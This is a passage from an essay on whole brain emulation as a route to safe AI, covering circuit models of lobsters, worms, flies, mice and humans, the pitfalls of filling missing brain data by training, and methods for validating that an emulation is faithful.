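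A defender could answer that observing a behaviour is easier than understanding it. The oxytocin researchers could recognise a burst long before they could explain one, and enough recordings of brain activity might let researchers do the same for the rest of the brain. This answer is reasonable for neurons that are easy to reach in a laboratory animal, but much less convincing for the human circuits behind patience or honesty, because nobody has recordings of them.

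### Does ignorance save any work?

Copying a brain without understanding it sounds easier than working out how it functions because people tend to picture a few kinds of neuron arranged into a huge variety of circuits. Byrnes compares N, the number of component types that scientists have to characterise to copy the brain part by part, with M, the number of functional circuits they have to explain to reverse-engineer it. If N is much smaller than M, copying takes much less work than reverse-engineering.

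He suspects that the two numbers are about equal. N is large if the brain is full of oddities like the synaptic triad in the thalamus. This junction joins three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of them sends its output through its dendrites. He argues that M can't be more than hundreds or perhaps a few thousand, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must specify the rest of the body as well as the brain.

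The number of items is only half of the calculation. The work required is roughly:

copying the parts: N × (work per component type)

reverse-engineering: M × (work per circuit)

If N and M are equal, the easier route is the one with less work per item, and Hanson and Byrnes disagree about which that is. Hanson thinks that cells are small and of limited complexity, and that scientists already have fairly good signal-processing models of some types. Byrnes, who studies what particular brain mechanisms are for, admits that he finds such questions more tractable than most people do. He bases his estimate of N on a few striking examples rather than a count. The genetic limit on M is the firmer part of his argument, but a thousand circuits could still take centuries if each were as hard as the oxytocin system.

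If Byrnes is right, builders who could choose freely would reverse-engineer the brain, because that takes less work, and this would lead to readable code that other people can modify. They would build an unreadable emulation only if they accepted extra work and computing costs for the sake of safety.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a copy of someone's connectome would not have that person's psychology, because the connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. A drug can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing any connections between neurons.

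Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is the biological theory of consciousness, which he associates with the philosopher Ned Block. It holds that conscious experience requires the particular biological machinery of brains, so a software copy would feel nothing. Mandelbaum adds that desire and motivation seem to involve feeling, so the copy might want nothing and do nothing. Without desires it might not even have beliefs, and such copies would be "giant calculators" that people could neither control nor understand.

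The other option is what Mandelbaum calls subneural functionalism. On this view, a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of, but the parts that matter are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. A software copy could then have a mind, but its builders would need to know and record far more than the wiring. He concludes that this undermines non-organicism, the assumption that made emulation look easier than other routes to advanced AI.

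His argument is convincing against copying a person from the wiring alone, because such a copy would lose the differences in calmness and aggression that make one person safer than another. But Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed copying only the wiring. Their electrophysiology models include the effects of modulating chemicals, and their metabolome models include neurotransmitter concentrations.

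They also have a good reply to the second option. Mandelbaum treats a need for more information as a need for more understanding of the mind, but builders can need more of the first and less of the second. If the relevant parts are molecules, builders need far more data, bigger computers and a lot more chemistry, but they don't need a better theory of thought. In the extreme case, simulating every molecule would take no psychology at all. Subneural functionalism does still threaten emulation, because a simulation that detailed would be hopelessly impractical.

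As for consciousness, Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation good enough to fill a human job does not seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption. Mandelbaum grants for the sake of argument that mental events are physical events and that a computer can calculate everything neurons do. If it did so correctly, it would also calculate the signals that neurons send to the muscles. The copy would then get up, argue and solve problems as the original would, even if it felt nothing, as the biological theory might imply.

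### Thirty neurons in a lobster

Even with a complete list of the right parts, builders would still have to give each part the right numbers. The best-studied example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have had its wiring diagram for decades. They still can't fully explain how even small portions of it work, according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes but says he hasn't checked.

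Part of the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire one after another in a repeating cycle. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, wanted to know how precisely a lobster has to set its neurons and synapses to get this rhythm. They built a simplified model with one neuron for each group and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron, which made 150 combinations, and five or six strengths for each synapse, from no effect to an overwhelming one, which made 135,000. Then they simulated every possible circuit:

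150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the range of the real animals. These circuits were very different. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum. Two circuits could produce almost the same rhythm even though the strengths of their synapses and the electrical properties of their neurons differed by a factor of three or more.

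The model leaves out two of the real circuit's neuron types, merges several others, and ignores the shape of the cells. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show that real circuits vary this much. Measurements from living tissue give some support to the claim, however. Prinz and her colleagues cite cases in which the electrical properties of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, report from experiments that a circuit's settings can compensate for differences between its neurons.

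Many settings of the ganglion will do for someone who needs only a working rhythm. Byrnes points out that a programmer can ignore the ganglion and produce a rhythmic oscillation in one line of code. He thinks that most useful things the cortex does will also turn out to have a function that people can understand and program, however messy the biology. He is much less sure about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where an instinct may exist because it helped slightly more often than it hurt, with no tidy principle behind it. He locates the drives behind compassion and morality in those regions. So the parts of the brain that matter most for safety may be the hardest to replace with a simpler program, and may be the ones that builders most need to copy exactly.

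The lobster results are more worrying for someone who wants to copy a particular animal. Each neuron and synapse strength in the database was plausible by itself, yet almost 98% of the combinations failed to match a real lobster. Modellers who combine measurements of different properties from different animals may easily get one of the combinations that fail. This matters for human emulation because Schons expects the first models to pool data from many brains.

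Modellers could instead adjust the numbers until the rhythm looks right, but they could end up with any one of 452,516 circuits and couldn't tell from the rhythm which is closest to the original lobster's. Prinz and her colleagues note that a real pyloric circuit also has to work when various chemicals change its neurons and synapses, and that fewer of their model circuits might do so. Two circuits that look identical in ordinary conditions could therefore behave differently when exposed to a hormone.

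## What happens when training replaces missing brain data?

When modellers lack a measurement, they can use a computer to estimate the number. They set a target, such as a recording of brain activity or the right answers to a task, and the computer gradually adjusts the model until the model's output comes close. This process is called training, and companies make language models the same way. It costs far less than measuring, and it often works. But the lobster circuits showed that very different numbers can produce nearly the same output, so training may find numbers that differ from the brain's.

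Existing brain models vary widely in how much they rely on measurement and how much on training. The makers of one fly model adjusted a single number. Other researchers trained a network on people's choices in experiments and used no brain data.

### A worm with 300 neurons

Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm *C. elegans*, which ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and the open project OpenWorm has worked on simulating it since 2011. Zanichelli and colleagues largely blame missing measurements for the lack of a faithful emulation. Researchers have recorded the behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, so OpenWorm's modellers had to borrow values from other species. The worm's wriggling also makes its neurons hard to follow under a microscope. According to Schons,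 the best recordings capture about half the neurons when researchers hold the worm still, and less than a third when it moves freely.

Signals between the worm's neurons also often differ from what the wiring predicts. Randi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by using light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measuring how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differ because worm neurons also influence each other through chemicals they release outside synapses. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

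Lei Ma's team in China published one of the most complete worm models, BAAIWorm, in December 2024. It divides each neuron into small compartments with 14 types of ion channel and connects the neurons to a virtual body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The team's own institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, says in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* that the network covers all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list the full network as future work.

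Ma's team checked its single-neuron models against electrical recordings from five neurons, and set the others according to their functional group. The team then used a computer to adjust the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings of living worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards food quite realistically. When the team removed connections from the model, it moved forward less well, so the wiring contributes to the behaviour. But this is one behaviour, and nobody knows whether the fitted connection strengths match those of a real worm.

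Simeon and colleagues (2024) used much less biology. They trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, each with about 300 neurons, to predict each moment of activity from the moments before. The predictions stayed accurate for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each, or roughly 20 seconds at best. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which extra data reduced the errors, that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. That is about 30 times as much data for predictions that last about nine times as long.

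### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best evidence for copying without understanding comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with the same simple equations for each:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input arriving from other neurons. Without new input, both v − V and g fade away, at speeds set by the time constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds). When a connected neuron fires, g changes by

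w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is plus if that neuron excites its neighbours and minus if it inhibits them. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then resets to its resting voltage.

Shiu's team took the number of synapses from a connectome and the signs from software that identifies each neuron's chemical messenger in microscope images. It took the other values from earlier fly research, except for the 0.275 millivolts. The team chose that figure so that a fairly strong taste of sugar would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. To do this, the team had to know which neurons detect sugar and what MN9 does, but it didn't need a theory of what happens between them.

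The model's behavior depended mostly on the wiring. With the real connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation. When the team shuffled the strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, helped attract flies to food, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. The team then activated the same neurons in living flies and confirmed that they suppress feeding.

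Overall, 91% of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Of the 164, 106 came from a single screen in which the team activated one type of neuron at a time and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted extension for 11 types, and 10 of those predictions were correct. It predicted no extension for the other 95, and 4 of those predictions were wrong. That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But only 14 types actually caused extension, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. Outside the screen, the model was right 84% of the time, which is still impressive with only one adjustable number.

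The causes of these failures matter for a human emulation. Neurons in the model are silent until excited, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. The model therefore missed a cell type that probably works by releasing other neurons from inhibition. It also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model has no hunger, learning or internal state. It predicts reflexes well, but the safety argument is about a person's motives and how that person would change over months of work.

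### Training a fly's visual system on a task

Real neurons differ in their electrical properties, but Shiu's model gives them all the same ones. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to set these properties. They built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained it to detect movement in videos. Training set 734 numbers for the properties of the neurons and synapses, according to Shiu and colleagues. The trained network's neurons behaved much like those in real flies, agreeing with measurements from 26 earlier studies that had not been used in training.

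So training can sometimes recover real biology, given the right wiring and task. But choosing the task requires knowing what the circuit does. Lappalainen and colleagues could train for motion detection because biologists had spent decades establishing that these circuits detect motion. Nobody can specify an equivalent task for the circuits behind a person's honesty.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested how far a network's wiring alone determines its activity. They made an artificial "teacher" network to stand for the brain, and a "student" with the same connections but unknown neuron properties. The shared wiring often did little to make the student's activity match the teacher's. But adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could make the activity of the student's other neurons match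 too. This is encouraging for flies and fish, in which researchers can record many neurons. It makes the shortage of recordings from human brains more serious, because even a perfect connectome would not make up for it.

### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The announcement claimed much more than the work showed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* described behaviours driven by the brain's own circuits, and said the underlying brain model was 95% accurate. That figure is the same as the score on the proboscis screen, where always answering "no" would score 87%.

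Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as a combination of published parts. The brain is mainly the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and Lappalainen's network supplies the vision. The body is an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from body to brain and back.

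More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Eon reads out only a few of them, and its staff chose by hand how strongly each one affects turning or speed. The leg movements come from controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. Visual signals enter the brain model but hardly affect what the simulated fly does, and Eon calls them somewhat "decorative". The company also warns against treating the simulated fly as proof that wiring alone can recover an animal's behaviour.

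The video therefore adds little evidence about the brain model. Shiu's team had already simulated the feeding and grooming circuits without a body, and the walking came from training.

Another group of neuroscientists showed how misleading trained movement can be by putting a worm's brain in a simulated fly's body. They randomly connected the fly's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained a separate network to turn the activity of its motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though a worm has no legs and its entire nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly uses to control its legs. The neuroscientists concluded that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain, because all the learning happened in the trained network.

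### Models of mice and people

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, modelled part of the mouse brain without data on its wiring. They showed films to mice, recorded tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and trained a network to predict how each neuron would respond. The network also predicted responses to images unlike those in its training, such as moving dots, and needed little new data to model another mouse. More surprisingly, the numbers that training had assigned to each neuron helped to predict its anatomical type, although the network was not trained on anatomy. This is some of the best evidence that training on neural activity can recover hidden structure. However, the network only models how the visual cortex responds to what a mouse sees, and modelling a mouse's motives or its learning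 over several days would be a much harder test.

Whole-brain models of humans rest on weaker data. The Fudan University researchers tuned their human-scale model, whose wiring was guessed, to functional MRI scans of someone looking at pictures. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the tuned model's simulated scans had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex, and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. After further training, the model predicted how people would rate the pictures emotionally. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the actual ratings, which means they explained about 43% of the variation. These results don't show that the simulated neurons are accurate, because each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an enormous number of different brains could produce the same average.

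Centaur is at the far end of the scale and uses no brain measurements. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and in nearly every experiment it was more accurate than the models psychologists had designed for the purpose. It could also predict choices in experiments whose story or structure had changed.

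Centaur imitates people in general, so even a perfect version could not replace an emulation of one trustworthy person. It also does some things that no human can. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, in which people usually manage about seven. The language model it was built on does not have human memory limits, and training on human choices evidently did not add them.

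### Reading a neuron's behaviour from its appearance

The wiring of a dead brain will keep for as long as researchers need to photograph it. They have to record activity while the brain is alive, and that becomes much harder as brains get bigger. Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for how many neurons researchers can record at once, cell by cell:

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once |
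|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 300 | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 with one high-density probe |

Even in small animals, the recordings capture less than the figures suggest. The usual technique makes active neurons glow, and in worms and fish researchers often take only 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to catch individual signals. Sessions last minutes or hours, and the animal often can't move its head. In humans, surgeons insert the probe during brain operations and typically record for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every cell in a human brain will probably remain "permanently out of reach" for physical and ethical reasons.

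Under one proposal for filling in missing brain data, researchers would first record neural activity in small animals, stimulate individual neurons to see what each one causes, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same animals. With enough of this data, they could train a model to infer how a neuron behaves from its appearance and molecules. They would then apply the model to a mammal's brain for which they had only a scan of the dead tissue.

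Some of the data for the first step is arriving. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announces the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It also describes a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. In an electric fish, researchers combined the wiring of a hindbrain circuit with other data to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensations. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. The model shows that a static map can help explain learning, but it covers only part of a fish's hindbrain and required other kinds of data.

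A model of the whole worm would require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, as well as data from many animals, according to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*.

The plan's last step, from animals to people, is the most doubtful. Few of the worm's neurons send the sharp electrical pulses that human neurons use. Electron microscopes reveal little about a neuron's molecules, and a newer method, which swells the tissue before imaging it, has shown only about 20 kinds of protein at a time. Researchers can test human neurons in slices of tissue removed during surgery, or grow them in a dish, but neither method shows how a neuron changes over weeks in a living person.

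Even if the plan succeeds, it may produce a more ordinary person than the one in the scan, because a trained model tends to produce values close to the average when evidence is weak. That hardly matters to a drug company that wants a typical brain. But if the person scanned was unusually trustworthy, each average value could remove a little of what set them apart.

### Uploading without neuroscience

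A commenter on Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes a workshop group's conclusions about "lo-fi (low-fidelity) uploading". The group agreed with Byrnes that modelling every biological detail would take far too many resources. But it thought that people who only want a safe AI that behaves like a human can aim to reproduce the behaviour directly instead.

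The commenter proposes starting with mice. Researchers would put cameras and sensors all over a laboratory, including on the mice, and build an accurate simulation of the laboratory and the animals' bodies. They would train a network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict, from a brain scan, the numbers that the first network needed for that particular animal. Using both networks, they could combine whatever scans and behavioural data they had for any individual. Neuroscience would help them design the networks, but in principle the plan doesn't require it.

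The idea is based on distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another. People who describe photographs reveal something about how their visual systems work, so a network trained on millions of descriptions partly reconstructs those systems. The commenter claims only that training recovers some of the original structure, and sees no reason to model receptor proteins if they don't affect what the system does.

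Brain imitation learning is a related idea that also uses recordings of brain activity. A volunteer would wear recording devices and have a brain–computer interface, and a network would learn to predict the next moment of brain activity and behaviour from everything before it. Engineers would then run the copy by repeatedly feeding the network its own predictions. Supporters expect this to take less data than building an intelligent system from scratch, because imitating a trained network is usually easier than training a new one.

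Simeon's worm models use the same method on a small scale, and their predictions lasted about 20 seconds. Better recordings would help, but longer training on the same signals would not recover what the recordings leave out. They miss whatever the volunteer never brings to mind while the devices are running, such as a childhood betrayal that may be the reason she refuses to lie. A brain scan might capture that memory in her synapses. Human motives also depend on pain, hunger and hormones, and on structures deep in the brain that a surface interface can't reach.

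### Why training weakens the case for trust

The case for trusting an emulation depends on the copy working the way the trusted person does. Critics of emulation research point out that each part supplied by training makes this less likely. Training can produce any mechanism that meets its target, and a nonhuman mechanism that does so is much easier to find than the one in the person's head.

Training also favours ability over character, because ability is easier to measure. Engineers will soon notice that a copy can't finish a proof or follow a conversation, and they can train it until it can. They have no comparable way to detect a slight loss of compassion. A team that keeps training a half-finished emulation until it becomes useful may therefore make it more capable but less human.

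This matters most for learning. Researchers know least about changes in neurons that take hours or days, and they have the fewest recordings of them, so plasticity rules are among the parts a team would be most tempted to fill in by training. The critics imagine a copy that matches a person almost perfectly for 30 seconds and passes every short test. But whenever the copy learns something, an artificial rule changes it in a way that the person's brain would not have changed, and the differences build up. At 1,000 times human speed, a month of such learning would take about 43 minutes.

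The team could leave out long-term learning, which would make the copy less likely to drift. But the critics think a copy that can't learn would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

Researchers who train models to imitate brains have a serious answer, partly because other researchers also fit their models. Shiu's team adjusted one number and Ma's team adjusted many, so a rule against trained parts would reject nearly every brain model. The test should be whether the trained parts behave like the original in the ways that matter. The mouse and fly results show that they sometimes do, even in situations outside their training.

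They also think that people differ less than their wiring suggests. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a proposal to assemble a brain from trained modules (an AUNN is a type of neural network), points out that human brains develop from almost identical genes and learn about the same world. Two artificial networks can do nearly the same thing even if they have no numbers in common, and this seems to become more common as networks get better. A model trained on data from many brains might therefore need only a little information about one person to copy that person well.

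Under this proposal, a separate module would stand in for each brain region. Researchers would train each module on data from its region, and the whole assembly on brain-wide signals such as EEG, or even on the person's IQ and answers to a personality questionnaire. Whenever they had scanned a region well enough to simulate it properly, they would replace the trained module with the simulation. They would start with the regions that most distinguish one person from another. The proposal leaves many details of the brain-wide training to be worked out.

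This is a sensible way to spend a limited scanning budget, and it partly meets the objection because the trained parts would be temporary. A team could leave trained modules in place for early vision, where small errors probably do little moral harm, and copy the regions that shape character as exactly as possible. According to the same proposal, personal identity survives large changes in most of the brain but is extremely sensitive to damage in places like the prefrontal cortex. However, if Byrnes is right about where compassion and morality come from, the team would also have to copy the hypothalamus and brainstem. These lie deep in the brain, and nobody can record large numbers of their cells in a living person, so researchers would be most likely to need training in the regions where its mistakes would do the most harm.

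Training an emulation to match a volunteer's answers to a personality questionnaire is also a poor way to reproduce the traits that matter for safety. The questionnaire can distinguish a cautious person from a reckless one, but thousands of different minds would give the same answers. Very few volunteers have had to decide what to do with a thousand copies of themselves and control of a data centre, so no recording would show how they decide. A faithful copy would make that decision through the volunteer's own mental processes, whereas a trained one would extrapolate, with results that depend partly on the network's design.

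Lo-fi uploading may still be worth doing as a way to improve on existing AI. Language models already imitate people using only written text, and adding brain recordings might make them more human. Engineers would have to demonstrate that improvement by testing each model, because they could not rely on the volunteer's good character as the makers of a faithful emulation hope to do.

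## How could anyone check that an emulation is faithful?

The makers of an emulation can rely on the volunteer's good character only if they know that the copy is faithful. Checking this is also the step that is hardest to do without understanding how the brain works. The engineers who moved the old insurance program to a new machine could easily check it by entering last year's customers and seeing whether the premiums came out the same. They didn't need to know how the program worked, because the same input always produced the same premium and they had a record of the correct ones. This kind of check is harder for an emulation, because a brain responds a little differently to the same input each time and scanning destroys it.

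Builders also have to find the fault when a test fails. Suppose they start an emulation and it has a seizure. The fault could lie in the scan, the tracing of the neurons, the model of one cell type or the numbers for one chemical. To find it, they would have to test parts of the brain separately, which requires some idea of what a healthy part does.

### Koene's change of mind

The neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and later founded the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research towards it. When MIRI interviewed him in 2014, he agreed with non-organicism, the assumption that builders need to understand the brain's parts but not the whole. He recommended system identification, in which researchers choose a piece of brain, decide which signals going in and out of it matter, record those signals, and fit a function that turns the inputs into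 the outputs. His example was Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a structure that people need to form lasting memories. Koene expected the method to work more widely because neurons often signal in bursts and in redundant groups, which makes the brain more predictable.

However, he told MIRI that validation would be "tough" if researchers chose small pieces of tissue arbitrarily, and that a better understanding of the brain's components would help.

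By 2021 he gave this difficulty much more weight. In the podcast episode *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021), he said that he might once have stressed that builders need to know only the underlying mechanisms, and that this was a little naive. It assumes they have collected the right data, chosen the right model, and correctly converted the data into the model's numbers, which they can confirm only by testing. Before they can ask whether a model is Steve's hippocampus, they have to check that it works like a human hippocampus, which requires a fairly good understanding of how one works.

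Koene still thinks that nobody has to understand Steve. Builders would learn enough about human brains in general to make a model they can test, then fill it with data from Steve's scan. This saves part of the black-box idea, since Steve's memories and values could remain an unreadable mass of numbers. But the result looks a lot like the emulation that worried Byrnes, in which the learning machinery is readable and only the tables describing the person are not. (Whether such knowledge would help AI developers is a separate question.)

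Koene makes a strong case that testers must know what each part of the brain does, but a weaker case that they must be able to explain how. Testers need to know what a hippocampus is for in order to choose the inputs that matter, because it can receive far more patterns of input than anyone could try. Recording many real hippocampi and checking that the model's outputs fall within the same range would not be enough, since a model might match the average activity of a real hippocampus and never store a memory. Someone who knows that the hippocampus stores memories would think to check this, even without knowing how it does so.

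### Why there is no exact standard to match

Comparing neurons moment by moment can't test whether an emulation is faithful, even if the copy and the original are given the same experience. Chaos amplifies tiny differences, so even a perfect copy would diverge from the original, and a mismatch in a particular neuron at a particular moment is no evidence that the copy is bad. If a difference of one part in a million doubled every tenth of a second, it would be as large as the signal itself after two seconds, because twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. Small differences can affect behaviour too. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed.

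Testers have to compare patterns instead. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists many they could use, such as how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their signals vary, which neurons tend to fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These comparisons can catch mistakes. For example, if a program advances the model in time steps that are too long, neurons can fire in unison when they shouldn't, and the effect fades as the programmers shorten the steps.

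An emulation will never match the original brain on every measure, so somebody has to decide which mismatches matter. A 2% difference in firing rates might be harmless in one region and change a person's temper in another. Linssen and Koene admit that nobody can yet read the meaning of neural signals in general, which makes it hard to know what a test based on those signals measures.

The comparison also needs good recordings of the original brain, and researchers must make them all before the scan because they can't go back for more. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has captured every signal from more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal, even the smallest. Datasets that combine activity and wiring from the same individual are extremely rare. For a human, the recordings would cover only a tiny fraction of the brain.

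The copy also can't confirm that it is faithful. Linssen and Koene mention that people checking a map of a fly larva's brain found some synapses missing from the map. Similar omissions in a map of a human brain could erase some of the copy's memories. The copy might not notice the gap, and a copy that had become slightly less compassionate might feel entirely normal.

Even a flawless copy would have reasons to differ from the original. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body would change someone's personality, needs and goals. If the copy of a cheerful man is gloomy, the scan may have gone wrong, or he may be reacting to his situation as the original would have. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the copy under controlled conditions right after the upload, before such changes build up. That is sensible, but errors in how the copy learns are hardest to see then.

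### Errors that take months to appear

Short tests would miss errors in the plasticity rules, because those errors affect the copy only as it learns. Testers could run the copy through six months of experience at high speed, but the original would not have lived through those months, so they would have nothing to compare the result with.

Measuring the rules directly is also hard. Imaging a synapse in fine detail destroys the tissue, so researchers can't watch at that resolution as the same synapse changes over a week in a living brain. Neurons in a dish allow repeated measurements, but may not behave as they would in a person.

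The brain's moment-to-moment signalling seems fairly robust, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. Learning and mood are more sensitive to chemistry. Some sedatives make it harder to form memories, antidepressants change how people process emotions, and lack of sleep makes it harder to store what was learned. Genes matter too. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. A common variant is associated with better working memory.

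So an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably still be coherent. It might resemble the original on long-term medication, with the same memories and sense of humour but different moods, a different way of learning, and less (or more) self-control. Friends would recognise this person, and the change might even be an improvement. But doctors who prescribe a drug know what it did to thousands of earlier patients, while no one would have seen the effect of a particular modelling error before. The original's record of good conduct would also be weaker evidence about the copy, as it would be about a person who had started taking an untested drug.

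Larger errors could do more harm. Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature.

### Practising on tissue with a known answer

In a short chapter on validation in their 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom compare neuroscience to the early days of software, when programmers fixed bugs as they came across them. They say neuroscientists mostly test their data by repeating experiments or investigating when something odd happens. A project as large as an emulation would need testing at every stage, as large software projects do.

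One proposal is to build a "gold standard" model of a small piece of brain in as much detail as possible, then simplify it step by step to find the point at which its behaviour changes. If replacing the chemistry of a synapse with a single number makes no noticeable difference, later models can leave the chemistry out.

They also suggest testing reconstruction software on "phantom datasets". A program grows artificial neurons, connects them, and produces images of virtual slices through the network. Researchers run their software on the images and can check exactly whether it recovers the network, because they made it. Koene had already helped to develop such a program, NETMORPH. Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* applies the same idea to the step from brain data to working model, which the foundation says is very hard to evaluate without a known correct answer. Competitors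 receive data from artificial circuits, and the organisers score their reconstructions on structure, behaviour and internal activity.

These methods suit builders who want to copy a brain without understanding it, because software can compare two networks without anyone knowing what either is for. They should be good at catching mistakes in tracing and fitting, but they are much less useful for finding biology that nobody knew to include. If the gold standard model omits a chemical signal, a simplified version can match it perfectly and be wrong in the same way. For example, artificial tissue made before 2008 would have lacked the mechanism that synchronizes oxytocin neurons, because physiologists had not yet worked it out, and only a comparison with a living animal could have exposed the omission.

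### Judging the copy by what it does

Someone who wants to avoid learning how the brain works could test the copy's behaviour instead of looking inside it. Psychologists already have many suitable tests. Linssen and Koene mention the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells, along with tests of memory, planning, language and social understanding. The volunteer would take the tests before the scan, and the copy would take them afterwards. Their scores should match even where the volunteer does poorly, so if the volunteer was dyslexic, the copy should be too.

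There is no agreed set of tests, and nobody has established how closely an emulation's scores should match the original brain's. Linssen and Koene think even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues want standard tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, said in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

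A model can match an animal's behaviour without matching its biology. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built their walking fly with a worm's brain in *The digital sphinx* to warn of this. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Eon's video, in which the ability to walk was already built into the simulated body. It adds that a simple virtual world may allow only one sensible action at any moment. The Foundation wants testers to look at internal activity too, including when the fly isn't doing a task. A human emulation could have the same problem if engineers trained a network to turn its signals into speech, because the network might supply some of the fluency and good manners itself.

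Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original try to tell whether they are talking to the person or the copy. A husband of thirty years can notice that something is off without any theory of the brain. He can also ask about things nobody wrote down. If the copy remembers what his wife whispered at a funeral in 1998, the memory almost certainly came from the scan and not from training on her letters. This is good evidence that the copy is more than an imitation, but weaker evidence about her values, because a copy could keep the memory and lose some of the kindness. The husband also has little basis for judging the copy in a role he has never seen his wife in, such as running a data centre.

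### What success in animals would establish

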